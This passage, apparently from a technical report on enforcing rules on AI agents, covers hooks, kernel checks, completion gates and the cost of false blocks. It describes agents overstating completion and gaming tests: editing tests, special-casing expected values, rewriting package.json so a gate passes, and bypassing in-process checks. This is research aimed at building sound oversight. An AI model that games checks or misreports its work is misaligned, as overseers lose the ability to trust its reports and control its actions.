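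3. The hook has a filter that admits only shell commands, and this command passes.
4. A second filter admits only `rm` commands, which delete files. If the model had requested `npm test`, the process would end here and the hook's script would never start.
5. The script receives the full command, finds `rm -rf` in it and prints a decision to deny the call, with a reason.
6. Claude Code cancels the call and gives the model the reason.

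For a milder command such as `rm file.txt`, the script returns no decision, so the command still has to pass Claude Code's ordinary permission checks. If several hooks return different decisions on the same call, Claude Code applies the most restrictive one. This matches Schneider's theory, which implies that several monitors running together enforce all their rules.

As *YUL* (2026) explains, the model receives the hook's message in place of the tool's result and can then try a corrected call. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the agent complied much more often when told which rule it had broken. After their enforcement system detected a violation, the agent went on to comply in 97.7% of cases with this explanation and 31.4% without it.

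A hook that runs after a tool call can't prevent the call's effects, so it suits obligations that code can fulfil or repair afterwards, such as formatting a file or writing a log entry. It can also report a problem to the model, for instance by running a linter on the edited file and returning the errors. Anthropic also offers an event that fires whenever a given file changes on disk, so a hook can keep that file formatted even when a shell command changes it.

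A completion gate suits requirements on the finished product and on steps the agent must have taken along the way. Li and colleagues propose a design in which the agent may claim that a requirement is met, but only evidence from an outside check can establish it. That evidence expires when the files it depends on change. They built this partly because agents' claims were unreliable. Across seven models on SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks, agents claimed completion more often than they passed the official tests, by 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points.

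Li and colleagues also point out that a completion gate usually doesn't constrain what the agent does before it tries to finish. If the agent has deleted a customer's data, refusing to let it finish doesn't bring the data back. To prohibit an irreversible action, the code needs to check before the action happens.

In a fixed workflow, the test step always follows the repair step, so there is no need to check whether the agent ran the tests. *RunAgent* (2026) tries to combine this guarantee with plans written in ordinary language. The user writes the steps as free text. An interpreter looks for a small set of reserved keywords, such as one that repeats a step for every item in a list, and deterministically executes the structure they specify. This makes plans easier to write, but the guarantee depends on the interpreter recognising the keywords and expanding them correctly.

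The last place to check an agent's actions is the operating system. A tool call can start a program that writes files, opens network connections and starts other programs. A hook that runs before the call can inspect the command but not everything the program then does. The operating system handles those actions, whichever program requests them.

### Checks in the operating system

Zheng and colleagues' ActPlane puts checks inside the Linux kernel. A language model reads the project's rules and the repository, then translates each rule into a short formal one. A compiler turns the formal rules into checks that run whenever the agent, or any program it started, performs a relevant operation. A rule can block the operation, terminate the program responsible, or only send the agent a message.

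ActPlane enforces rules about past actions by attaching labels to programs, files and network connections. For example, a project might keep its passwords in a file called `.env` and have a rule against sending them anywhere. A program that reads the file receives a label, which spreads to any program it starts and any file it writes. The rule applies if a labelled program then tries to open a network connection, however many steps separate it from the original read. Labels never disappear by themselves, so in a long session they can spread to harmless programs and restrict them unnecessarily.

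The researchers compared ActPlane with checks at other levels, using 38 rules from their survey. For each rule, a coding agent produced five runs. Two came close to a violation but complied, and three broke the rule, one directly through a tool call and two indirectly. The researchers replayed each run and let the tested agent, which used Qwen3.6-27B, take up to five more steps. They counted a violation as resolved if the agent ended up complying, and a compliant run as correct if nothing wrongly interfered with it.

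| Type of check | Violations resolved (of 114) | Compliant runs handled correctly (of 76) | Correct overall |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A model judges each tool call | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Fixed text patterns on each tool call | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| Tracking of data between tool calls (FIDES) | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane with explanations | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

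The systems performed about equally well on direct violations. ActPlane's lead came mainly from indirect violations, where the forbidden effect occurred inside another program and the tool call looked harmless. By design, two-thirds of the violations were indirect, so the overall percentages exaggerate the difference for an agent that mostly breaks rules directly. Zheng and colleagues built the benchmark themselves and used a language model to judge the outcomes, though people reviewed a sample of its judgments. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced the model in the tested agent, the judge and the model-based filter, ActPlane's score was similar, at 77.4%.

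The comparison between the two versions of ActPlane is less affected by the choice of examples. Both detected about three-quarters of the violations, but the version without explanations resolved far fewer, because agents that received a refusal without an explanation rarely found a compliant alternative. The explanations also increased the number of compliant runs that went wrong from 1 to 18.

ActPlane slowed a replay of typical agent work by 1.9% with 32 rules active. The slowdown was larger for a demanding task, compiling the Linux kernel, but stayed below 8.4% even with 100 rules. These figures cover only running the checks when no rule fires, and exclude the work of writing the rules or recovering from a block.

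### If the check itself crashes

A check is a program and can have bugs, so the builder has to decide what happens to the agent's action when the check returns no result. The check fails open if the action goes ahead and fails closed if the action stops.

Claude Code's hooks fail open on most events. For a hook that runs a script before a tool call, the usual outcomes are these:

| What happens to the script | By default | With `onFailure` set to `block` |
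| :- | :- | :- |
| It ends with code 0 and no decision | Ordinary permission checks follow | Ordinary permission checks follow |
| It ends with code 2 | Call blocked | Call blocked |
| It crashes with another code | Call not blocked | Call blocked |
| Claude Code can't find it | Call not blocked | Call blocked |
| It exceeds its time limit | Call not blocked | Call blocked |

The default can surprise programmers, because failing programs conventionally exit with code 1. A script that detects a forbidden command and exits with code 1 doesn't stop the command unless it also prints a valid decision to deny it. If the path to the script is wrong, Claude Code shows an error notice, but every command the script should have inspected still goes through. Anthropic advises developers to watch for that notice the first time a new hook runs.

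Security engineers have long preferred the opposite default. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes "fail-safe defaults" among its design principles, meaning that a system should refuse access unless it has positive grounds to permit it. This protects against a faulty check, but it also lets one bug stop all work. In Anthropic's example, a missing script that should inspect shell commands blocks even `ls`, which only lists files. That risk is reasonable for a rule against deleting customer data, but it makes little sense for a formatter, because the worst result of failing open is an untidy file.

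Completion gates are an exception, because Claude Code doesn't let the developer make them fail closed. If the gate's hook crashes or exceeds its time limit, the agent can still finish. Blocking at that point would send the model back to work, and the model can't repair a hook that won't run.

Even when a completion gate exits with code 2, Claude Code lets the agent finish if the script's error output reports a missing file and its normal output is empty, because it treats the hook itself as broken. The short test gate shown earlier could trigger this by accident, since it sends all test results to the error output. If a test fails because the code under test can't find a file, Claude Code may treat the failed test as a broken hook. A developer who relies on such a gate should deliberately make it fail in several ways and confirm that it blocks each time.

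### Where the guarantee ends

The classical model of a reliable check is the reference monitor, which dates from 1972. The lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* describe a monitor that gets control on every relevant event, blocks any event that would violate the policy, and is protected from subversion. An agent's checks can fall short on each of these points.

A check can't enforce a rule on actions that never reach it. ActPlane covers more actions than a hook on tool calls does, but it still misses some. Zheng and colleagues tested it on 361 workplace tasks that tempted an agent into unsafe actions. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. Of the other 28, some involved harmful messages or file contents, which ActPlane doesn't inspect. In others, the agent changed something inside a separate service, such as a database,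 where ActPlane had no check. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it.

Some obligations involve no operation that a kernel could block. Zheng and colleagues looked for suitable tasks in OctoBench, whose checklists cover many kinds of instruction, and found only 21 of 217 where the user's request included a rule that ActPlane could enforce.

A hook's filters can also miss commands. Claude Code tries to work out which commands a line of shell code will run, but Anthropic describes this filtering as "best-effort" and recommends using the separate permission system instead of a hook for firm prohibitions.

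Translating rules into code can also introduce errors. A translated rule can be too narrow and miss violations, or too broad and block permitted actions. GPT-5.5 translated all 607 rules that ActPlane could enforce into valid code, at about three cents each, and only two needed a second attempt. But valid code can still be a wrong translation. In the comparison above, rules that were too broad caused 17 of ActPlane's 18 wrong interventions. Zheng and colleagues then showed the translating model each violation that ActPlane had failed to resolve and let it revise the rule once, which raised the detection rate from 77.2% to 94.7%. Some of the examples used to measure this had also guided the revisions, so the result shows that the rules could be repaired, but not how well they would work on new cases.

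Builders also cannot always find such mistakes by analysing the rules in advance. Ray proves that if a rule language allows two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero, no program can determine for every rule whether it could ever fire. A program can always determine this for a simpler language with spending caps and a ban on sending after access is withdrawn, so restricting the language to simple rules makes them possible to check as well as easier to read.

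Finally, the agent may be able to change the check. Kaptein and colleagues note that many agent frameworks run their safety checks inside the agent's process. An agent that can write and execute code could in principle write code that bypasses them. They recommend evaluating actions outside the agent, where people can also inspect and update the checks independently.

In ActPlane, a privileged process loads the main rules before the agent starts, and the agent has no permission to alter them. The agent can add its own rules while it works, but these can only restrict it further. Zheng and colleagues therefore make a strong claim only for the preloaded rules, and describe the agent's own rules as help for an agent that is trying to comply.

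In Claude Code, how well a hook is protected depends on where it is defined. Project hooks are in a settings file inside the repository, and Claude Code normally applies changes to that file without a restart. A setting in the same file can turn off all ordinary hooks. An organisation's administrator can instead define hooks in managed settings, which project and user settings cannot disable. A developer without managed settings can add a hook that blocks edits to the settings file, though an agent that can run shell commands may have other ways to change it.

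An agent can still bypass the check in a protected hook if it can change what the hook runs. The test gate calls `npm test`, and the repository's `package.json` defines what that command does. An agent with permission to edit that file could replace the test suite with a command that always succeeds, and the gate would let it finish without fixing the date bug.

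## When is an enforced check worth its cost?

A check costs money to build and run, and any check that can block an action (a gate) will sometimes block one that broke no rule, which is called a false block. Gate precision is the share of a gate's blocks that were correct.

### Four gates on an airline's bookings

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a company's written policy. The airline's tools allow actions that the policy forbids. The cancellation tool, for example, confirms that a booking exists and then cancels it. The agent receives no error and may tell the customer that nothing went wrong. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of failures were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported a problem.

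The researchers wrote four gates, each a short piece of code that checks the proposed call against the current database. One blocks a cancellation if the fare, timing or insurance rules it out, or if a flight has already been flown. The others block wrong baggage changes, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the agent has not yet read. Each rejection includes the reason.

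The experiment covered 50 tasks, each run five times with the gates and five times without. The gates raised the number of successful runs from 74 of 250 (29.6%) to 105 (42.0%), a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). A replication with new random seeds and 15 runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent. The estimated chance of completing the same task five times out of five, averaged over tasks, rose from 8.0% to 26.0%.

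Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where a gate rejected at least one call. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. Blocking helps here because τ²-bench scores the final state of the database, so a forbidden change usually makes the run fail, while an agent whose call is blocked can still succeed.

With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. This result is less certain because the confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and the experiment was not replicated. The gates rejected calls in 43 of the 250 runs, so the stronger model was still attempting forbidden changes. In three tasks where the gates rejected calls, however, success fell.

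Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested the gates on the same 50 tasks, and the replication reused those tasks with different seeds. They also didn't test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well, or measure how much of the gain came from the explanation given with each rejection.

### Why one gate did most of the work

Reddy and colleagues audited the gates by comparing each rejected call with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a rejection as correct if the reference solution also avoided that call. They also audited a fifth gate, for basic-economy fares, which they had left out of the main test. The last column shows how success changed when they removed one gate from the set of five.

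| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Gate precision | Change in success without it |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

The cancellation gate helped because agents often attempted forbidden cancellations and the database held every fact needed to recognise one. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation. Agents with the gate solved this task in 16 of 16 attempts, and agents without the gate solved it in at most 1 of 16, because the gate checks the booking record rather than the customer's claims.

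The baggage gate was just as deterministic, but 40 of the 42 changes it rejected were ones the reference solution makes. Its code consistently enforced a rule that didn't match the policy as the benchmark applies it.

Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the gain. It made 161 of the 257 correct rejections, and it was the only gate whose removal lowered success. But the drop was only 2 points, far less than the total gain of 12.4 points. The gates may overlap, since an agent that tries to cancel a booking it has not read breaks two rules at once. Precision doesn't guarantee that a gate helps, either. The passenger-count gate was right every time it fired, but it fired only nine times, and success was higher without it.

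### When the tools already check

In τ²-bench's retail tasks, many tools enforce their own rules. If an agent tries to cancel an order that has already shipped, the tool returns an error and changes nothing, so a gate for the same rule is redundant. On eight retail tasks, 40 of 64 runs succeeded without gates and 37 of 64 with them, a difference that chance could explain. One gate also had a bug that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted. When a builder controls the tools, it is usually better to put such a rule in the tool itself.

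Task success may not reflect all of a gate's value, though. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) compiled the written policies for both domains into gates and tested them with a smaller open model, Gemma 4 26B. In the airline tasks, the share of database changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. In retail, success barely moved (52.4% without the gate, 50.2% with it), but violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Most of the changes the retail gate rejected were ones the customer had not confirmed, and the tools don't check for confirmation.

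The benchmark counted many of those runs as successes. Without the gate, 52 of 239 successful retail runs contained a violation, compared with 11 of 229 with it. The benefit depends on how strictly one reads the policy. When one "yes" from the customer is allowed to cover several announced changes, the gate reduced retail violations from 13.6% to 5.3%.

### From an instruction file to 788 checks

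An airline has one policy, but a coding agent meets different rules in every repository. ContextCov, the system in Sharma (2026), in *CONTEXTCOV*, therefore generates its checks from the instruction file:

1. It divides the file by its headings, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests. A model rewrites each instruction as a rule that makes sense on its own.
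2. A model sorts the rules into four groups: commands, source code, module structure and design principles.
3. A coding agent writes a Python check for each rule in the first three groups. The system accepts a check only if its syntax is valid and it survives a trial run.
4. While the agent works, small wrapper programs intercept commands such as `npm` before they run. Other checks parse the code and trace which modules import which. A second model judges the design principles, and its verdicts only produce warnings.

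Sharma tested ContextCov with GPT-5.2 as the agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python repositories. A model wrote the instruction files from each project's existing documentation and settings, and ContextCov turned them into 788 checks. One comparison group had only the instruction file. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the agent's work against the file and sent back comments. Feedback from the checks and from the reviewer could each run for up to five rounds.

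| | Instruction file only | Model review | ContextCov |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Patches with no detected violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Mean time to produce feedback | – | 134 s | 28 s |
| Mean total time per task | 328 s | 461 s | 422 s |

The compliance figures are weaker evidence than they look, because ContextCov's own checks did the scoring and the agent had already received feedback from them. The 88.3% mainly shows that an agent can satisfy a check once it has seen the error. Human annotators examined 384 violations that the checks had flagged in existing code and upheld 82.8% of them. When the reviewing model scored the final patches, 30.1% were clean with ContextCov, barely more than the 29.2% with the file alone.

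The 50.3% for model review is especially doubtful. The paper reports identical results for that group, 151 clean patches and an average of 1.01 violations, whether the checks or the reviewing model scored the patches. The two methods disagree widely on the other groups, so one of the two identical entries may be an error.

The result for task success doesn't have this problem, because it was measured with the benchmark's own tests. With ContextCov, the agent solved 22 tasks that it failed with the file alone, and failed 9 that it solved with the file alone (p = 0.031). Extra rounds of feedback probably don't explain the whole gain, since model review was allowed the same number of rounds and didn't help. The checks made the average task take 29% longer. In pylint, the repository with the most checks, the number of solved tasks fell from three of six to none, though six tasks are too few to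 show that the checks caused the drop.

### A rule for deciding

A builder can compare the benefit of a check with its costs. The calculation needs eight quantities:

- N: the number of occasions on which the rule applies
- v: the share of occasions on which the agent would break the rule without the check
- r: the share of violations that the check catches
- L: the average loss from a violation
- f: the share of permitted actions that the check blocks
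- B: the average cost of a false block
- c: the cost of running the check once
- K: the cost of building and maintaining it

The check pays for itself if

N(vrL − (1 − v)fB − c) > K.

The first term in the brackets is the loss avoided per occasion, and the second is the cost of false blocks.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent will change 10,000 bookings and break a rule in 2% of them. Each violation costs $50. An enforced check catches 90% of violations but also blocks 0.5% of permitted changes, at $5 each. It costs $2,000 to build and $0.01 per booking to run. Per booking, the check saves 0.02 × 0.9 × $50 = $0.90, loses 0.98 × 0.005 × $5 = $0.0245 to false blocks, and costs $0.01 to run. That leaves $0.8655, or $8,655 over all the bookings, well above the $2,000 build cost.

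Changing one value at a time gives very different results:

| Change | Return before building cost | Return after building cost | Gate precision |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | $8,655 | $6,655 | 79% |
| f rises from 0.5% to 20% | −$900 | −$2,900 | 8% |
| v falls from 2% to 0.2% | $550 | −$1,450 | 27% |
| L falls from $50 to $1 | −$165 | −$2,165 | 79% |

A gate's precision is the share of blocked actions that are actual violations. It equals vr / (vr + (1 − v)f), where v is the share of all actions that are violations, r is the share of violations the gate blocks, and f is the share of permitted actions it blocks by mistake. In the example, permitted actions outnumber violations by 49 to 1, so even a modest false-block rate produces more false blocks than correct ones. At f = 20%, the gate blocks 180 violations and 1,960 permitted changes.

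If we ignore building and running costs, blocking saves money whenever precision exceeds B / (L + B). In the example, this threshold is only 9% because a violation costs ten times as much as a false block. The airline study's baggage gate made 20 false blocks for every correct one, so it would break even only if a wrong baggage change cost 20 times as much as a false block. In the last row of the table, the gate is as precise as before but loses money because each violation costs so little.

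A check written in plain code usually adds negligible overhead. Yu and colleagues' gate took about three microseconds per decision. Verifying each change with a model instead took 347 model calls over 250 conversations and made the conversations 74% longer, with no significant difference in task success.

Moving work into code can even reduce running costs. In *Grow the Harness, Not the Context*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model write code for recurring decisions, such as when to retry or stop, and kept the agent's own model for questions of meaning. This cut the cost of model calls by 74–99% compared with an ordinary tool-calling agent, not counting the cost of writing the code. In one test with a 120-billion-parameter model, 50 research tasks cost $0.87 instead of $6.70. That saves about 12 cents per task, so if the code cost $2,000 to develop, it would take about 17,000 tasks to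 recover the expense.

The work of building enforced checks is easy to underestimate. Yu and colleagues paid about a dollar to have a leading commercial model extract the airline rules. But when they used their smaller model's rules without checking them, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. One retail rule blocked every tool, including the two for identifying customers, until the agent had identified the customer.

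### How to avoid false blocks

The false-block rate depends heavily on which condition the check tests. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied actions that become unsafe because something changes after the agent has looked. For example, an agent may see that a data snapshot has passed validation and decide to publish it. Before it does, another program may add a harmless audit note to the record, or it may mark the validation as failed, which makes publishing unsafe.

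The researchers compared three checks on 1,600 harmless changes in a real database. The first blocked the action after any change anywhere in the system, so it blocked every time. The second blocked the action after any change to the record itself, which happened in 80% of cases. The third tested the facts that make publication safe, such as the validation result, and never blocked the action. All three stopped every unsafe action of the kinds the researchers had specified in advance.

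Zheng, Long and colleagues also tested the checks on five hazards that the precise check's conditions did not mention. The precise check missed all five, while the two broader checks caught three. A broad check can catch dangers that nobody listed, but it also produces many false blocks.

If a model makes the judgement, the share of violations caught (r) and the rate of false blocks (f) rise and fall together, as Ray's analysis implies. In the worked example, (1 − v)B / vL = 4.9, so tightening the threshold is worthwhile only while each percentage point added to f adds at least 4.9 points to r.

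Another option is to block only on checks that don't raise false alarms. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested checks on 9,930 shell commands. Checking that the syntax was valid and the program existed caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. Adding a check on each command's options raised that to 95.8%, but also flagged 7.0% of valid commands, because the help texts it relied on were incomplete. The paper's design blocks on the first two checks and only warns on the third.

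The cost rule supports this choice. With 2% of commands invalid, also blocking on the third check would be worthwhile only if an invalid command did more than about 7.5 times as much harm as a false block. Most invalid commands just produce an error message, so they probably do less harm than that.

Warnings work only if the agent acts on them. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents that had to report a count using data from a service that could be wrong without showing an error. Agents gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the faulty runs, and in 71.2% when a model warned them that the result looked suspect. Enforcement was far more effective, but on fault types the designers had not planned for, it reduced correct answers from 38.9% to 19.0% as well as wrong ones from 61.1% to 24.5%.

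### When the rule needs adjusting

An operator may consider one loss of $5,000 worse than a hundred losses of $50, but the cost rule treats them as equal. Suppose an agent without a check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking a patient database on each action. The chance of at least one leak over 10,000 actions is 63%. A check that catches 90% of leaks reduces that chance to about 10%, which may still be far too high. An exact check that covers every route would reduce it to zero.

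In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) argue that for such losses, whether code can rule out an action matters more than how an agent usually behaves. They found that code could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements in three benchmarks, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks, such as validating the inputs to a tool.

Attackers make r unreliable because they look for cases that a check misses. In a simulated bank, Yu and colleagues' gate blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attacks, the agent sent the money to someone the customer had dealt with before, which the rule allowed.

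Rules with many legitimate exceptions fail for a different reason, which is that they block ordinary work. Yu and colleagues also tested a rule that an agent in a workplace chat system may act only on people, channels and addresses that the user has named. It reduced successful attacks from 70.5% to zero, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, because those tasks often involve reading a message and acting on a name in it. For travel bookings, a similar set of rules lowered success only from 75% to 70%. The false-block rate therefore has to be measured on the agent's actual work. ContextCov deliberately allows some false blocks. It turns "Use pnpm" into a ban on three other package managers everywhere in the repository, and leaves developers to clarify the rule if that is wrong.

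Often nobody knows v before building the check, but the builder can run the check without blocking anything and count what it would have stopped. Yu and colleagues replayed one rule over recorded conversations from a simulated telecom helpdesk and found it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. A trial with no violations must still be long enough to show that the violation rate is below the break-even point. For the check in the worked example, that point is about 0.5%, and it takes roughly 570 occasions without a violation to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower.

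The estimate also applies only to the agent the builder tested. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) found that changing the scaffolding changed a banking agent's rate of conduct violations by up to 11.5 percentage points with one model and not at all with another.

The number of calls a live gate blocks can exaggerate its benefit. In *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), the gate blocked 1,702 calls across two sets of guarded τ²-bench runs, but many of them would have done no harm, such as requests for tools the agent didn't have. One set of unguarded runs contained at least 33 forbidden calls that had changed something.

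Finally, the rule assumes that a correct block avoids the whole loss. In one of the airline tasks, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five times. If half of the correct blocks in the worked example left the agent stuck, and having a person finish each of those tasks cost $20, the return before subtracting the cost of building the check would fall from $8,655 to $6,855.

An enforced check disrupts an agent's work less when it explains why it blocked an action. Zheng, Long and colleagues blocked actions that had become unsafe and recorded how often agents tried them again. Agents retried after 48.2% of blocks when they learned only that the record had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy, but after only 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and its current value. Sankar and colleagues found that four of five models had higher task success when refusals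 came with an explanation.

### The case for trusting the model

A model can recognise an exception that the author of a rule forgot. The airline's policy forbids most changes to basic-economy bookings but allows a change of cabin, which Yu and colleagues' compiled rule also blocked. Their handwritten reference rules contained the same mistake, so the two sets agreed on all 228 airline calls that the compiled rules would have refused. A model exposed the error when it read the full policy and accepted some of those calls. But that model was not reliable enough to replace the gate. In a separate audit, it disagreed with the reference rules 77 times, and in 30 of those cases it got the facts wrong.

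A more general argument is that stronger models will make checks redundant. Hong and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of τ²-bench runs with a violation from 52% to 20%, and both models are now well behind the best. As v falls, a gate catches fewer violations but mistakenly blocks just as many permitted actions. In the worked example, a tenfold fall in v reduces gate precision from 79% to 27%, and a new check is no longer worth building, though an existing one is still worth running.

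Some evidence suggests that enforcement can hold a capable model back. Sankar and colleagues tested five models and found that gates with explanations changed task success by −6.5 to +4.4 percentage points, with the largest model losing the most. But they ran each task only once per condition, and the effect did not change steadily with model size. Hong and colleagues found that code-based checks maintained or improved task completion on all three benchmarks they used.

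The argument that stronger models need fewer checks works best for rules whose violations do little harm and are easy to reverse. It also assumes that violations become rarer as models improve, which isn't true of every rule. GPT-5.5, a later model than any in the airline study, never withdrew a banned contribution when asked to. People also give stronger agents more to do. If the violation rate v falls tenfold while N rises from 10,000 to 100,000, the agent breaks the rule as many times as before, and the check in the example returns about $5,500 before subtracting the $2,000 it costs to build.

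## Who should run the tests, format the code and keep the logs?

Testing involves writing the tests, running them, working out what a failure means and reporting the result. Running the tests takes no judgement, so code can do it. Writing a test and interpreting a failure depend on what the software is meant to do, so they usually require a model or a person.

### Four jobs in testing

A useful test for the date bug has to check that the function reads 03/04/2026 as 3 April. The faulty function doesn't show that this is the intended date, so the model has to find that out from the developer's request, the documentation or the rest of the code.

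Agents do write tests in practice. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project has accepted) from 391 Java repositories. Agents had helped with 18,375 of them and left no trace in the other 95,759. For changes of the same size in the same repository, the odds that a pull request changed test code were 1.65 times as high when an agent had taken part. Pull requests with an agent added tests more often than the others, and modified or deleted them less often.

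So agents don't typically delete inconvenient tests in merged work. But reviewers had already accepted all of these changes, and people had also worked on the agent-supported ones, so the data can't show what agents do to tests before people review or edit their work.

Agents are less dependable at running checks. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that agents ran a recognisable check after only 6.2–13.6% of their editing turns, counting checks made before the next edit or the end of the run. Code can run the test suite every time, and it should also record the result because, as Smyth and colleagues showed, an agent's final report is not reliable evidence of what it did.

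Code that records test results can have its own faults. *IACDM* (2026) describes a trial in which a hook meant to record test results failed in four of 12 projects. The hook inferred success from the wording of the output instead of reading the exit code. In one case the test program worded its summary in a different order, and in another a setting had suppressed the summary. When the hook found no result, it treated the tests as failed. In all four projects the agent got past the gate by feeding the hook genuine output from a test run, and said so, but the hook would also have accepted invented output.

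Exit codes can mislead too. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that his own scoring program had counted failed tests as passed. The commands ran the tests and then printed a file, so the exit code came from the printing, which succeeded. A sound record therefore needs the exit code of the test command itself and the version of the files tested. It also needs to allow three results: passed, failed and not observed.

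Interpreting a failure is harder to automate. Suppose an old test in the repository expects 03/04/2026 to give 4 March. After a correct repair, that test fails with the same exit code as a botched repair would produce, so somebody has to realise that the test is wrong.

Tests can also go out of date without failing. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which three coding agents could repair failing tests. The agents did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour, because they worked from test failures.

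A second model can help with interpretation. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of getting an agent's work checked, using seven models on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. In some designs, the scaffolding rejected the agent's first attempt to finish and prompted it to continue, without running any tests. In others, a cheaper model started with a fresh context, ran its own checks and sent its findings to the agent. The table gives the range of average results across designs of each kind.

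| | Rejection message | Separate reviewer |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Gain on Terminal-Bench | 2.1–6.0 points | 5.9–9.5 points |
| Gain on SWE-bench Verified | 4.1–6.2 points | 3.9–6.6 points |
| Cost on Terminal-Bench, relative to no check | 1.60–1.76× | 1.13–1.25× |
| Cost on SWE-bench Verified, relative to no check | 1.48–1.56× | 1.00–1.04× |

On one task, an agent tested its own search pattern and declared it finished. The reviewer then tried a line with the date before the network address. The pattern missed it, and the agent fixed the pattern. Asking the agent to recheck its own work sometimes made the result worse. In one run, an agent told to recheck a web deployment published test content to the live branches, left it there and failed a task it had passed without the reminder. The averages also don't show the large differences between models, some of which scored lower with a gate than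 without one.

### Why a gate invites gaming

An agent can satisfy a completion gate that requires passing tests by fixing the function, or by changing the tests or writing code that recognises them. Researchers call the second approach cheating, reward hacking or gaming. If a test contradicts the task, the agent can pass only by gaming, and the gate gives it a reason to do so.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures test gaming with tasks that no honest solution can pass. It alters the tests in existing coding tasks in two ways. The "one-off" version changes one expected value, so that a test might require 5 where the specification implies 4. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a second that contradicts it. The instructions tell the agent to stop and report a faulty test, and not to tailor its code to the tests, so any pass counts as gaming.

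GPT-5 gamed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting versions of tasks from SWE-bench, which involve real repositories. It gamed only 2.9% of the one-off versions of single-function puzzles from LiveCodeBench. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, even though they were told not to. OpenAI's models used more varied methods. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so contradictory tests could both pass.

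Zhong and colleagues also tested several remedies:

| Change to the set-up | Effect on gaming | Drawback |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Hide the tests | Falls to almost zero | Agents solve fewer ordinary tasks |
| Make the tests read-only | Edits to the tests no longer work | Agents can still write code that recognises a test |
| Allow one submission instead of up to ten | Falls from 38% to 33% on average | Success on ordinary tasks falls from 83% to 80% |
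| Let the agent stop and ask for a person | Falls from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 | Much smaller effect for Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Use stricter instructions | Falls from 66% to 54% for GPT-5 | Most of the gaming remains |

The effect of the instructions varied enormously. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench puzzles, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's gaming from 92% to 1%.

These models are now more than a year old. Ghosh ran the LiveCodeBench part with Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models in 2026. Sonnet 5.5 gamed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 gamed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 gamed 2 of 120 (1.7%). Every case was in the one-off version, where Sonnet's rate was 43%. Each time, the agent added a special case to the function so that it returned the wrong value the test required.

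Adding one sentence to the instructions made Sonnet game far fewer tasks. It gamed 22 of 60 one-off tasks with the ordinary instructions, 6 when the instructions added that the session was recorded, and 1 when they added a sentence forbidding special-casing. Sonnet did about as well as before on the ordinary versions of the tasks, but with only 30 of them, Ghosh could have detected only a large drop.

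The timing suggests that repeated rejection is not the main cause. Of the 55 gamed solutions that Ghosh analysed, 16 contained the special case in the first version, before the agent had run any test. The number of earlier failed test runs did not predict whether a run ended in gaming. The agents could read the test file, and many wrote code to match the faulty line as soon as they saw it, which a cap on test rounds can't prevent.

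Ghosh studied one company's models on small puzzles, so his rates don't carry over to work on whole repositories, where Zhong and colleagues found far more gaming. But his work suggests a simple safeguard, which is asking agents for a final report. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned the special case in none of 52 runs. With it, the agents disclosed the special case in all 55. That is a much better record than agents had on false completion reports, perhaps because the request invited them to mention anything the user should know.

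### Protected and hidden tests

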